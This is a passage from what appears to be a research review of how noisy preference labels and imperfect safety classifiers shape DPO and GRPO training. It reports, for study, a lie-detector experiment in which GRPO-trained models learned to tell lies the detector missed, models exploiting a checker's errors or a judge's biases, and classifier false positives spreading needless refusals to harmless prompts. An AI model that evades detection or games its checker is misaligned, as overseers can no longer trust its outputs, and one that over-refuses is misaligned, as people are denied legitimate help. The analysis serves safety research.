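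| Method | Model with probe labels wins | Model with human labels wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17–34% | 61–67% |
| CPO | 20–35% | 31–61% |
| KTO | 25–41% | 40–52% |
| IPO | 21–85% | 6–45% |

The bad labels hurt DPO the most and generally hurt KTO and CPO less. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO is the most robust method, but their other results cast doubt on this. On two further datasets, IPO did worse with probe labels than with random labels for all five models, even though the probe was right more than 75% of the time on one of those datasets. Robustness to noise wouldn't explain this, so IPO's training probably went wrong in some way, perhaps because the researchers used one learning rate for all four methods.

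The human check leaves the question open because people disagreed with the automatic judge about one Llama model with 3 billion parameters. People preferred the IPO version with probe labels in 76% of comparisons, while the automatic judge chose the version with human labels more often, by 45% to 34%.

DPO with probe labels beat the supervised fine-tuned model it started from, winning 57% to 79% of the comparisons that were not ties. But it beat DPO with random labels by only 3 to 7 percentage points for four models and lost by 3 points for the fifth, so much of the improvement over the starting model may have had little to do with the labels. That makes the improvement weaker evidence for the claim that training helps even with 40% noise. HH-RLHF's responses come from other models, so training on them can change a model's style whichever response is labelled as chosen. Gao and colleagues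 used the model's own responses, which may be why random labels didn't help there.

Another of Galatolo and Beloucif's experiments puts a price on the errors. DPO on 2,500 pairs with human labels beat DPO on about 50,000 pairs with probe labels for all five models, while 1,000 human-labelled pairs were too few for four of the five. The formula for robust DPO in the previous section predicts almost the same exchange rate. With 38% to 43% of labels flipped, 50,000 pairs are worth

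$$50{,}000 \times (1-2\varepsilon)^2 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ to } 2{,}900$$

clean ones. The match may be partly luck. With 64 pairs per update, the runs on human labels lasted only 16 to 39 updates, but the learning rate was set to rise over the first 100. These runs never reached full speed, so a better-tuned run might have needed even fewer human labels to win.

### Flips on close pairs

Annotators and judges make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal, and reversing such a pair should do less harm than reversing a clear one. Gao and colleagues tested this by comparing uniform flips with two other kinds of noise. In one, the chance of a flip depended on how far apart the two rewards were. In the other, they added a random error to each response's reward and then compared the noisy rewards, much as an inaccurate scoring judge would. At the same overall noise rate, neither kind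 differed significantly from uniform flips.

The settings they used may explain this, because the two designs differ most at low noise rates, where no kind of noise does much harm, and hardly at all at 45%, where the harm is large. At 20% noise on the summaries, a pair whose rewards differ by 3 flips about 3% of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 0.5 flips about 36% of the time. At 45% noise, the chances are 41% and 48%, which is nearly uniform. With error bars from 5 to 10 runs, a modest advantage for close-pair flips could easily go unnoticed.

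### Ranking accuracy and generated responses

Im and Li tested their theorem with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many held-out pairs the trained model ranked correctly and did not test its generated text. Their data came from Anthropic's persona evaluations, sets of short statements that do or do not express a trait. The two traits were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot influence each other. They flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points, trained for two passes over the data, and averaged the results of 10 runs.

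Accuracy on safety precautions began an almost linear decline at a low flip rate, while accuracy on acausal trades stayed high up to a larger one. This pattern held for DPO, IPO and SLiC (which stops updating on a pair once its margin is large enough), and also when most of the flipped labels were on close pairs.

The likely cause is the distance between the two kinds of statement in the model's own representations. In Llama-3.1-8B this distance was 18.3 for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. It was smaller for both traits in Llama-3.2-3B, which tolerated flips worst, and larger in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model, which tolerated them best. The result shows that a flip rate that is harmless for one kind of preference can be harmful for another within the same model, but two traits are too few to conclude that preferences about safety are fragile in general.

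Ranking accuracy also does not reliably predict how well a model will write. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B with extra labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. They built these labels in two ways and trained a version of the model on each. One version ranked 80% of test pairs correctly and won 57.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The other ranked only 71% correctly, the same as ordinary DPO, but won 62.4%. The more accurate version had gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones.

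The researchers then replaced the strength labels with random ones. The first version's accuracy rose slightly, but its win rate fell. The random labels changed the recorded strength of preferences and not their direction, but the result shows that noise can make a model's responses worse without lowering its ranking accuracy. A flat accuracy curve like Im and Li's for acausal trades therefore does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is unaffected.

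### Noise that was there before

Many datasets already contain wrong labels before an experiment flips any. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on directing human effort to the hardest comparisons, reversed every label that its trained model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. DPO on the resulting datasets improved the starting model more than DPO on the originals did. Some of the reversals were probably mistakes, but the labels seem to have become more accurate overall.

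If a share ε₀ of labels is already wrong and a researcher flips a further share ε at random, the total becomes

$$\varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\varepsilon$$

because some of the new flips repair old ones. Starting from clean labels, 20% flips produce 20% noise. Starting from 25% wrong labels, they produce 35%, and 40% flips produce 45%. Two researchers who both report results "at 20% noise" may be working on quite different parts of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF for this reason.

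Experiments can also be hard to interpret when the labels were noisy before any were flipped. Kim and colleagues trained a model to turn a health worker's priorities into a scoring rule that decides which mothers get a phone call. An LLM judge supplied the labels, and the task was hard to judge well. Flipping 30% of these labels raised plain DPO's average reward under a human-written rule from 5,465 to 5,707, but lowered its win rate from 15.4% to 13.8%. The researchers suggest that the extra noise kept the model from fitting quirks in the original labels. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, the results are not clear evidence that the flips helped.

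The length of training also matters. Nishimori and colleagues trained an image network for 100 passes over the data, and it lost accuracy almost in proportion to the flip rate, whereas Gao and colleagues found a slower decline at low flip rates. Kim and colleagues and Ji and Wan ran DPO for one pass, so flips will probably do more harm in training with many passes than their results suggest.

### How far a classifier's errors resemble uniform flips

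The example classifier flips few labels compared with these experiments. Judging by Gao and colleagues' curve, even its higher flip rate, 12.5% with ties broken at random, should lower the win rate by only a modest number of points.

Most of the classifier's wrong pairs, however, are spurious rather than flipped, meaning that they rank one of two equally safe responses above the other. The standard experiment leaves out this most common defect because it only swaps responses that differ in safety. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closer to covering it, with stress tests on synthetic ties as well as flips. Its corrected loss treats a pair as a tie if both responses are similarly good or similarly bad, or if the model has too little evidence to distinguish them.

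A flip also misplaces both responses, putting the bad one on the chosen side and the good one on the rejected side. In a spurious pair, only one response is misplaced: the chosen one if both are unsafe, or the rejected one if both are safe. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the chosen responses matters most to the trained model, and the quality of the rejected ones much less. If the same is true of safety, a pair with two unsafe responses would do more harm than a pair with two safe ones. But the study measured performance on general tasks and did not count needless refusals as a separate harm.

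Uniform flips also differ from a classifier's systematic errors in being spread evenly over subjects. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when some pairs are more likely to flip than others, with the average flip rate in place of ε. But the average can hide a high error rate on one subject. Suppose 5% of all labels are flipped, and the flipped labels all concern one subject that makes up 8% of the pairs. Then 62.5% of the labels on that subject are wrong, which is enough to teach the model the opposite of what the developer wants there, while its overall win rate would barely change.

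The probe that Galatolo and Beloucif trained is a better stand-in for a safety classifier than uniform label flips are, because its errors follow patterns. On one dataset, its mistakes were concentrated in pairs whose responses differed in length. DPO performed poorly with the probe's labels, perhaps partly because of such patterns, but the researchers did not compare this result with DPO on labels with the same number of uniform flips.

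Data-poisoning studies examine preference data that an attacker has corrupted on purpose, the opposite extreme from uniform noise. *PoisonBench* (2024) attacks both helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, and repeats the attack on several other training losses, including one designed for flipped labels. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) studies attacks that flip the preference labels used in DPO. Because an attacker can pick the pairs that do the most damage, a well-planned attack should usually do more harm than classifier errors at the same flip rate. Classifier errors could still do more harm than uniform flips if they are all in the same direction.

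The choice of safety measure matters as much as the choice of which labels to flip. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which lets the chance of a flip vary from pair to pair, tells its LLM judges to give harmlessness the highest priority. But the judges return one overall verdict per comparison, which does not show how often either model wrote something harmful. Ji and Wan measured safety directly with Llama Guard, which rated 76.2% of plain DPO's responses safe. They report this figure only for training without added flips, so it is unclear whether the drop they found at 20% noise came with more unsafe responses.

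## How unsafe responses the classifier misses survive training

Two classifiers can have the same false positive and false negative rates, yet the models trained on their labels can differ greatly in how often they give unsafe responses. Training can remove nearly all unsafe responses if the classifier misses them at random. If it always misses the same ones, those responses survive, and they can become far more common than they were before training if they also score well for helpfulness.

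### Misses that are random on every draw

Suppose the reward is 1 for a response the classifier passes and 0 for one it flags. As explained earlier, the best policy then multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the response's reward.

When errors are random on every draw, the same response can earn 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next. The training objective contains only average rewards, so the averages go into the exponent. An unsafe response earns FNR on average, because that is how often it passes, and a safe one earns 1 − FPR. Dividing the unsafe total by the safe total gives the change in the odds of an unsafe response:

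$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} = \frac{e^{\text{FNR}/\beta}}{e^{(1-\text{FPR})/\beta}} = e^{-J/\beta}$$

The example classifier has a *J* of 0.75. If 10% of the starting model's responses are unsafe, training with β = 0.5 lowers that share to 2.4%, and training with β = 0.1 lowers it to about one in 16,000. The share approaches zero as β approaches zero.

A much worse classifier can reach the same result with a smaller β, as long as its *J* is positive. The poor classifier from earlier, with a *J* of 0.2, would need a β of about 0.027 to match the example classifier at a β of 0.1.

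### Misses that never change

Now suppose the classifier misses a fixed fifth of the unsafe responses every time and flags a fixed twentieth of the safe ones every time. Each response has a definite reward, so the exponential applies separately to the passed and flagged parts of each class:

$$\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}} = \frac{\text{FNR}\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-\text{FNR})}{(1-\text{FPR})\,e^{1/\beta} + \text{FPR}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\text{FNR}}{1-\text{FPR}} \quad \text{as } \beta \to 0$$

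As β falls, the flagged responses disappear. Unsafe responses that the classifier misses get the same reward of 1 as safe ones that it passes, so training doesn't shift probability between them. For the example classifier, the odds of an unsafe response can't fall below 0.2/0.95, or 21%, of their original value. If 10% of responses were unsafe before training, at least 2.3% will be unsafe afterwards.

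| β | Unsafe responses, random errors | Unsafe responses, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.55% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.006% | 2.3% |

The two columns are close when β is large, so it would be hard to tell from a cautious training run which kind of error the classifier makes. At β = 0.1, the columns differ by a factor of more than 300.

The floor equals the unsafe share of the responses the classifier passed before training. A developer can measure it by having people check a random sample of those responses. For the guards compared earlier, the floors are 4.6% for Llama Guard and 1.6% for Llama Guard 2. False positives also raise the floor a little, because removing safe responses leaves the missed unsafe ones as a larger share of those passed. If the example classifier's FPR were 50% instead of 5%, its floor would be 4.3%.

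DPO on fixed pairs leads to much the same floor for a different reason. The developer drops pairs in which both responses get the same verdict, so the training data contains no comparison between an unsafe response the classifier missed and a safe one it passed.

The floor also applies to each prompt separately, and averaging over prompts can hide large differences. In the extreme case from the section on preference pairs, the classifier misses every unsafe response on 20% of prompts and flags every safe one on 5%. The unsafe share falls to zero on the 76% of prompts where the classifier makes no errors. On 23% of prompts, every response gets the same reward, so the share stays at 10%. On the remaining 1%, the classifier passes only unsafe responses, so the model ends up giving only those. The average unsafe share is 3.3%, compared with 2.3% when the same error rates are spread evenly across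 prompts.

### Which misses the model can tell apart

Most guard models are deterministic, so one that misses an unsafe response once will miss it every time. But training a language model adjusts weights that all responses share, so making one response more likely also makes similar ones more likely.

If the model cannot distinguish the unsafe responses the classifier misses from those it catches, training can only make both more likely or both less likely, depending on their average reward. The result is then close to the random case, even though the classifier always labels the same response the same way. If the missed responses share a feature the model can recognise, it can learn to favour them separately. For example, the HarmBench classifier missed unsafe responses far more often when they were written as stories, which a model can easily distinguish from lists of instructions.

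Real classifiers probably fall between having fixed errors and having misses spread evenly. Suppose a fifth of unsafe responses are in a style the classifier misses 80% of the time, and it misses 5% of the rest. The overall FNR is still 20%. If errors are random within each group, then at β = 0.1 the share of unsafe responses falls to 0.5%. That is well below the floor for fixed errors, but about 80 times the share for misses spread evenly. Nearly all the remaining unsafe responses are in the missed style, so the classifier misses about 80% of them, and counting its flags would greatly underestimate how many there are.

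A smaller β would eventually remove these responses too, because they pass the classifier less often than safe ones. Unsafe responses remain however small β is only when some recognisable kind of them passes at least as often as safe responses.

### When the missed response is also more helpful

In the cases described so far, an unsafe response that the classifier misses receives the same reward as a safe one. On a dangerous request, it may receive a higher reward, because a response that supplies the harmful content can look more helpful than a refusal or a cautious partial answer. Several of the rewards described earlier allow this. Under the Qwen team's hybrid reward, for example, a harmful answer that Qwen3Guard passes can outscore any refusal.

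Suppose a missed unsafe response earns 1 more than a safe one for helpfulness, and a heavy penalty removes flagged responses entirely. With fixed misses, the odds of an unsafe response become

$$\text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{FNR}}{1-\text{FPR}} \times e^{1/\beta}$$

Starting again from 10% unsafe responses, a model trained on the example classifier's labels ends up with 15% at β = 0.5 and 56% at β = 0.25. At β = 0.1, almost every response is unsafe. Training makes the model less safe whenever β is below about 0.64.

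Lowering β made the model safer when there was no helpfulness bonus, but with the bonus it makes the model less safe, because a weaker KL penalty lets training shift the model further towards responses that earn the bonus. Improving the classifier has a limited effect, because the odds of an unsafe response are proportional to the FNR but grow exponentially with the bonus. Cutting the FNR from 20% to 2% lowers the unsafe share from 56% to 11% at β = 0.25, but the share would still be 98% at β = 0.1.

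Misses are much less dangerous when they are random. If flagged responses earn 0, an unsafe response earns 2 a fifth of the time, for an average of 0.4, compared with 0.95 for a safe one. Training still suppresses unsafe responses, to 1.2% at β = 0.25. The bonus would have to exceed 3.75 before unsafe responses earned more on average than safe ones. So the danger depends on the model being able to reliably produce the kind of response the classifier misses, and so earn the bonus every time.

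These are the theoretically optimal policies, and a real training run may stop well short of them. The starting model may also produce the missed response so rarely that training never samples it.

### Training with a lie detector

The experiment closest to this example concerns lies instead of unsafe answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. A response counted as deceptive if it directly contradicted information in the conversation. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

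Cundy and Gleave assigned a reward of 1 to a truthful response, 2 to a lie the detector missed, and −1 to a lie it caught. These rewards represent a labeller who prefers the lie unless something warns them about it. Cundy and Gleave turned the rewards into preference labels with the Bradley-Terry model, so a missed lie beat a truthful response in about 73% of the pairs that compared them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels, either with DPO or with GRPO and a reward model.

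With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of lies it caught. Once the TPR fell below about 70% to 75%, over 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The share was 93% in one run with a TPR of 57%, but only 8% in another with a TPR of 95%. With DPO, the share rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs.

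At a TPR of 70%, fewer than a third of the labels favour the deceptive response. The DPO models lied about as often as the labels favoured lies, whereas GRPO produced a model that lied nearly all the time. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration, because GRPO can discover which lies go undetected, while DPO sees only one fixed pair per prompt and has little chance to do so.

When the classifier's true positive rate was about 70%, roughly 90% of the answers from models trained with GRPO were undetected lies if the KL penalty coefficient β was below 0.05. The deception rate fell towards zero as β rose. β mattered much less when the true positive rate was about 90%, and it made no significant difference for models trained with DPO.

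These results match the formula in direction, but the formula predicts far more deception at high TPRs. At the default β of 0.1, a bonus of 1 multiplies the odds of a missed lie by 22,000, which should make lying the norm even if the detector misses only 1% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model didn't learn from the few missed lies in its training data. Their ablation supports this, because a more powerful reward model, trained on the true reward values, generally led to more deception at the same TPR. The honest models may therefore be honest partly because the reward model learned too little, and Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples.

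The detector caught about 68% of lies when its threshold was set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and about 91% when it was set for 1%. A developer who sets a strict threshold to avoid false alarms could therefore miss too many lies. False alarms did not damage the labels in this experiment, because a flagged truthful response only went to a more careful labeller and kept its reward. They would damage the labels in a pipeline where the classifier's decision is final.

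The 70% to 75% threshold may not hold for safety classifiers, because it comes from one dataset, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and simulated labellers who prefer lies by design. GPT-4o, which judged the final answers, agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so a measured deception rate of 8% may be partly judging error. The threshold is still a concern because the guards that Feng and colleagues tested had TPRs around it. Cundy and Gleave recommend a TPR above 90%, off-policy training such as DPO, a strong KL penalty, and monitoring with a detector that was not used for labelling.

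### Random errors in mathematics and code

Most experiments with imperfect rewards come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a checker compares an answer with a key or runs a program against tests. Researchers in that field call a wrong answer that the checker accepts a "false positive". Below, such an answer counts as a miss because it corresponds to an unsafe response that the classifier misses, and a correct answer that the checker rejects counts as a false flag.

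Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. In a simplified model with only good and bad answers, the share of bad answers *p* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. Every other term is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether bad answers become more or less common. If *J* is positive, they eventually disappear, and noise affects only how long this takes. If *J* is zero, their share stays the same on average, and if *J* is negative, they eventually replace the good answers.

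The slowdown from classifier errors grows as bad responses become rarer. With the example classifier's error rates, the model learns at 68% of the error-free speed when 10% of responses are bad, and at 32% when 1% are. With a KL penalty, learning stops before bad responses disappear. The share that remains depends on *J* and approaches zero as β falls. This agrees with the formula for random errors above.

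Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They used no KL penalty and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | Misses | False flags | Solved after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
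| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The gain after a fixed amount of training was roughly proportional to *J*, and the score collapsed when *J* became negative. The noisy runs had not caught up when training ended, so the experiment supports the claim about speed but does not show whether they would have reached the same final score.

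At a *J* of 0.3, misses did more damage than false flags. Over 80% of the answers in this experiment were wrong at the start, so misses added most of the noise. For safety training, the equation implies that random misses are the less damaging error when only 10% of responses are unsafe, because false flags then add most of the noise. Exchanging the example's two error rates would slow learning by about a quarter at that point, even though the classifier would miss only 5% of unsafe responses.

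Other experiments have found that training can tolerate many random errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. Training failed only when they reversed the rewards on 50%. Llama-3.1-8B, which started out weaker at mathematics, tolerated noise poorly.

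Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much the same in programming. With Qwen3-8B, reversing the rewards for all responses to up to 20% of prompts changed the average score by less than one percentage point. At 30%, the score fell by about two points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the true effect could range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

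Both teams reversed the reward for all responses to a prompt together. This kind of error is unusually mild for GRPO because it reverses every advantage in the group, so the average update still points in the right direction at any error rate below 50%. A safety classifier usually misjudges only some of the responses to a prompt. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the rewards of 10% of individual responses, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors. This result, from only two runs, suggests that errors on individual responses matter more, although Lv and colleagues had argued that they would hardly matter.

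### Errors that the model can reproduce

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, a task whose right answers can always be computed, and varied only the checker's mistakes. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each trained model answered correctly on the first attempt.

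| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Accepting a recognisable kind of wrong answer lowered them by 16 points or more, and in one case it destroyed the models' ability to do the task. The pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

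By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was passing nearly every wrong answer the models gave, up from a much smaller share at the start. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so there were no differences in reward for GRPO to use and the models stopped improving. The floor for fixed misses arises the same way. Once the only unsafe responses left are those the classifier passes, its verdicts no longer distinguish them from safe ones.

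The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. Responses that began with "Certainly" usually did the arithmetic correctly, while those that mentioned "python" tended to imitate running a program and make up a result. Egashira and colleagues checked this explanation with 51 three-word phrases, training one model for each. When a phrase was common at the start and tended to occur in wrong answers, rewarding it usually led to collapse. When a common phrase tended to occur in correct answers, the model reached a plateau. Rare phrases that tended to occur in wrong answers mostly faded without doing harm.

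This suggests checking how often the starting model produces each kind of unsafe response that the classifier misses, and how often the classifier misses it, rather than only the overall error rate. When Egashira and colleagues changed a checker to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both, the checker made fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse.

A systematic error is less dangerous if it happens only some of the time. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time instead of always, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped relying on "python" and learned almost normally. The same should hold for a safety judge that misses a kind of unsafe response only some of the time, because a safe response then gets a higher reward on average.

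Occasional access to a perfect checker helped in some cases. When training would otherwise have plateaued, using one every tenth step was enough that improvement was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using one every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the accepted pattern alongside correct reasoning.

GRPO can also make a missed response more common without any helpfulness bonus. In the model of Rad and colleagues, without a KL penalty, the good answer that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other good answers to the prompt. Wrong answers that a checker always accepts count as good ones, so the same should apply to them. Suppose the classifier passes one harmful explanation and two safe answers to a prompt, and the harmful explanation makes up 40% of the passed responses and each safe answer 30%. The harmful explanation would replace both safe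 answers, although most of the passed responses were safe at the start. On prompts where a harmful explanation started out rarer than a safe answer, it would disappear, and the model would end up below the floor.

### Why many imperfect checkers did no lasting harm

One objection is that developers often train models with flawed checkers and the models still improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes several examples. In one, a study by Zhang, incomplete tests accepted many wrong programs. Training rewards were about 8 points too high, but the model's accuracy on new problems was unaffected, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The tests' errors were systematic, but the model apparently did not learn to exploit them.

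A systematic error doesn't always harm the model trained on it. An instruction-tuned model that Egashira and colleagues trained never wrote "python", so the error that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. Whether a model will learn from a safety classifier's misses has to be tested, and can't be determined from the classifier's false negative rate.

The experiments with reversed rewards are weaker evidence for the objection. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, and they state that their controlled tests do not model persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with language models as judges, the results depended heavily on the judge. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 of error-free training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave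 kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct programs, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. They did only one run per judge, so the experiment can't show which differences between the judges mattered.

Lv and colleagues also tested reward models on open-ended questions, a task closer to safety labelling. Training with an 85%-accurate reward model gave only a 4% net advantage in win rate over training with a 75%-accurate one. The model trained with a 65%-accurate reward model was clearly worse. These figures measure general helpfulness, so they would not reveal a rare kind of harmful answer that all three reward models scored highly.

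Another reason for caution is that some of the models needed very little from the reward to improve. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and it reached 70.2% on MATH-500 before declining. If a reward that ignores correctness works almost as well as an accurate one, we can't learn much from the test about how harmful the checker's errors are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports that a model's tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well it could already do the task.

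*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama got worse from 50% in the same subjects, as did Qwen on graph problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics, so the literature probably understates the harm from random errors for other models and tasks.

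Language models that grade open-ended answers are a better comparison for safety judges, and their record is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge decided which criteria on a list each answer to a medical question met. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately gave judges eight biases. The trained models learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never learned to exploit the other two. A short trial run could therefore look harmless because it ended before the model learned to exploit the judge's error.

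Another difference is that in mathematics and code, a wrong answer that slips past the checker earns no more than a correct one, so a model that can solve the problem loses nothing by solving it. On a dangerous request, an unsafe response that the classifier misses may be the only one that earns the full helpfulness reward, and this advantage did the most damage in the calculations above. Only the lie-detector experiment included a reward of this kind, and its GRPO-trained models became overwhelmingly deceptive even though the detector still caught more than half of the lies.

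## How false positives become refusals and avoided subjects

When a classifier wrongly flags a harmless answer, what the model learns depends on the answer the developer pairs it with. If that answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse a request that it should have answered. If it is another ordinary answer, the model learns to avoid whatever feature set off the classifier.

### Counting the wrong refusals

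Suppose a developer has 90,000 harmless prompts and 10,000 harmful ones, and the starting model answers them all. The example classifier, with its FPR of 5% and FNR of 20%, flags 4,500 of the harmless answers and 8,000 of the harmful ones. The developer pairs each flagged answer with a refusal and labels the answer as the rejected response. Of the 12,500 pairs, 36% teach the model to refuse a harmless request.

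The share of wrong preference pairs grows as harmful prompts become rarer. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the classifier would flag 4,950 harmless answers and 800 harmful ones, and 86% of the pairs would be wrong. A safer starting model also raises the share, because it refuses more of the harmful prompts and so gives fewer harmful answers for the classifier to flag. If the model refuses 70% of the original 10,000 harmful prompts and 8% of the harmless ones, the developer gets 2,400 right pairs and 4,140 wrong ones, so 63% are wrong.

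Systematic classifier errors concentrate wrong preference pairs on particular subjects. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 23% of safe responses on one subject and 3% of the rest. If 9,000 of the harmless prompts concern that subject, they produce 2,070 of the 4,500 wrong pairs. If only 300 harmful prompts concern it, they produce about 240 correct pairs, so about 90% of the refusal pairs on that subject are wrong.

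The refusal is also the preferred response in every one of these pairs, and the 85,500 harmless answers that the classifier passed produce no pairs. In the example from the section on random flips, the developer also labelled passed answers as better than a refusal, so 95% of the labels on harmless prompts favoured answering, whereas here all of them favour refusing. A model that refuses everything fits every label in the dataset, so only the KL strength and the rest of the training data limit how far the model moves towards doing that.

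*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) shows how quickly one-sided data can make models refuse harmless prompts. For this test, five models were trained only on refusals of harmful Arabic prompts, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preference training. By step 10, after about 320 examples, three of the models were refusing more than 80% of harmless test prompts. The other two passed 80% by step 30.

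### Why refusals spread to other prompts

Training on one prompt changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the effect with a standard approximation. If the model trains on a refusal of prompt *x*, the probability that it refuses another prompt *x′* changes roughly in proportion to a similarity score:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

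*K* is large when the two prompts have similar gradients, meaning that the same weight changes would affect the model's output on both.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Afterwards, the two larger models resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process, rose above 20%. *K* between the harmful and the dangerous-sounding prompts was high throughout training. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

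When Lu and colleagues first trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, over-refusal fell, which supports their explanation. The prompts for that extra training came from XSTest, one of their five over-refusal test sets, so the other four are the fairer test.

In this experiment, the refusals spread from prompts that deserved them. A preference pair that wrongly favours refusal should do more harm by the same mechanism, because its prompt is harmless and so are many of the most similar prompts. DPO may add to the effect, since it makes the answer less likely as well as making the refusal more likely. Lu and colleagues tested neither point.

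### Refusal rates before and after preference training

Zbib and colleagues also trained models on more balanced data and measured refusals at each stage. They report the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses (*B*) and the share of harmful prompts that it refuses (*H*). A low *H* does not show how often a model responds harmfully, because some responses that are not refusals are also not harmful. Of 44 audited responses to harmful prompts that were not real refusals, 25 were harmful and the rest were confused, partial or safely redirected.

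In the runs below, 5% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals. DPO then used 10,000 pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer and 10,000 in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal. Each cell gives *B* and then *H*.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% / 69.9% | 18.6% / 92.4% | 13.7% / 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% / 71.1% | 22.6% / 92.8% | 17.9% / 86.1% |
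| ALLaM-7B | 19.4% / 86.2% | 16.5% / 92.3% | 16.3% / 88.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6% / 79.6% | 22.0% / 92.8% | 31.3% / 96.2% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts in three of the four models. DPO then reversed about half of the increase in the larger Qwen model and about a third in the smaller one. DPO raised Llama's refusals, although half of the preference pairs rewarded answering. The labels came from the source datasets, so a classifier's false positives can't explain the increases.

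The results also vary a lot between runs. Two Llama runs used another set of harmless pairs, which ranked one helpful answer above another. The runs differed only in the intended order of the training file, but one refused 29.5% of harmless prompts and the other refused 74.8%. The automatic refusal judge adds uncertainty. In a balanced audit sample, it counted refusals on 16.7% of harmless prompts, while human reviewers counted 23.3%. An experiment that added a few wrong refusal pairs would need many repeated runs to detect their effect.

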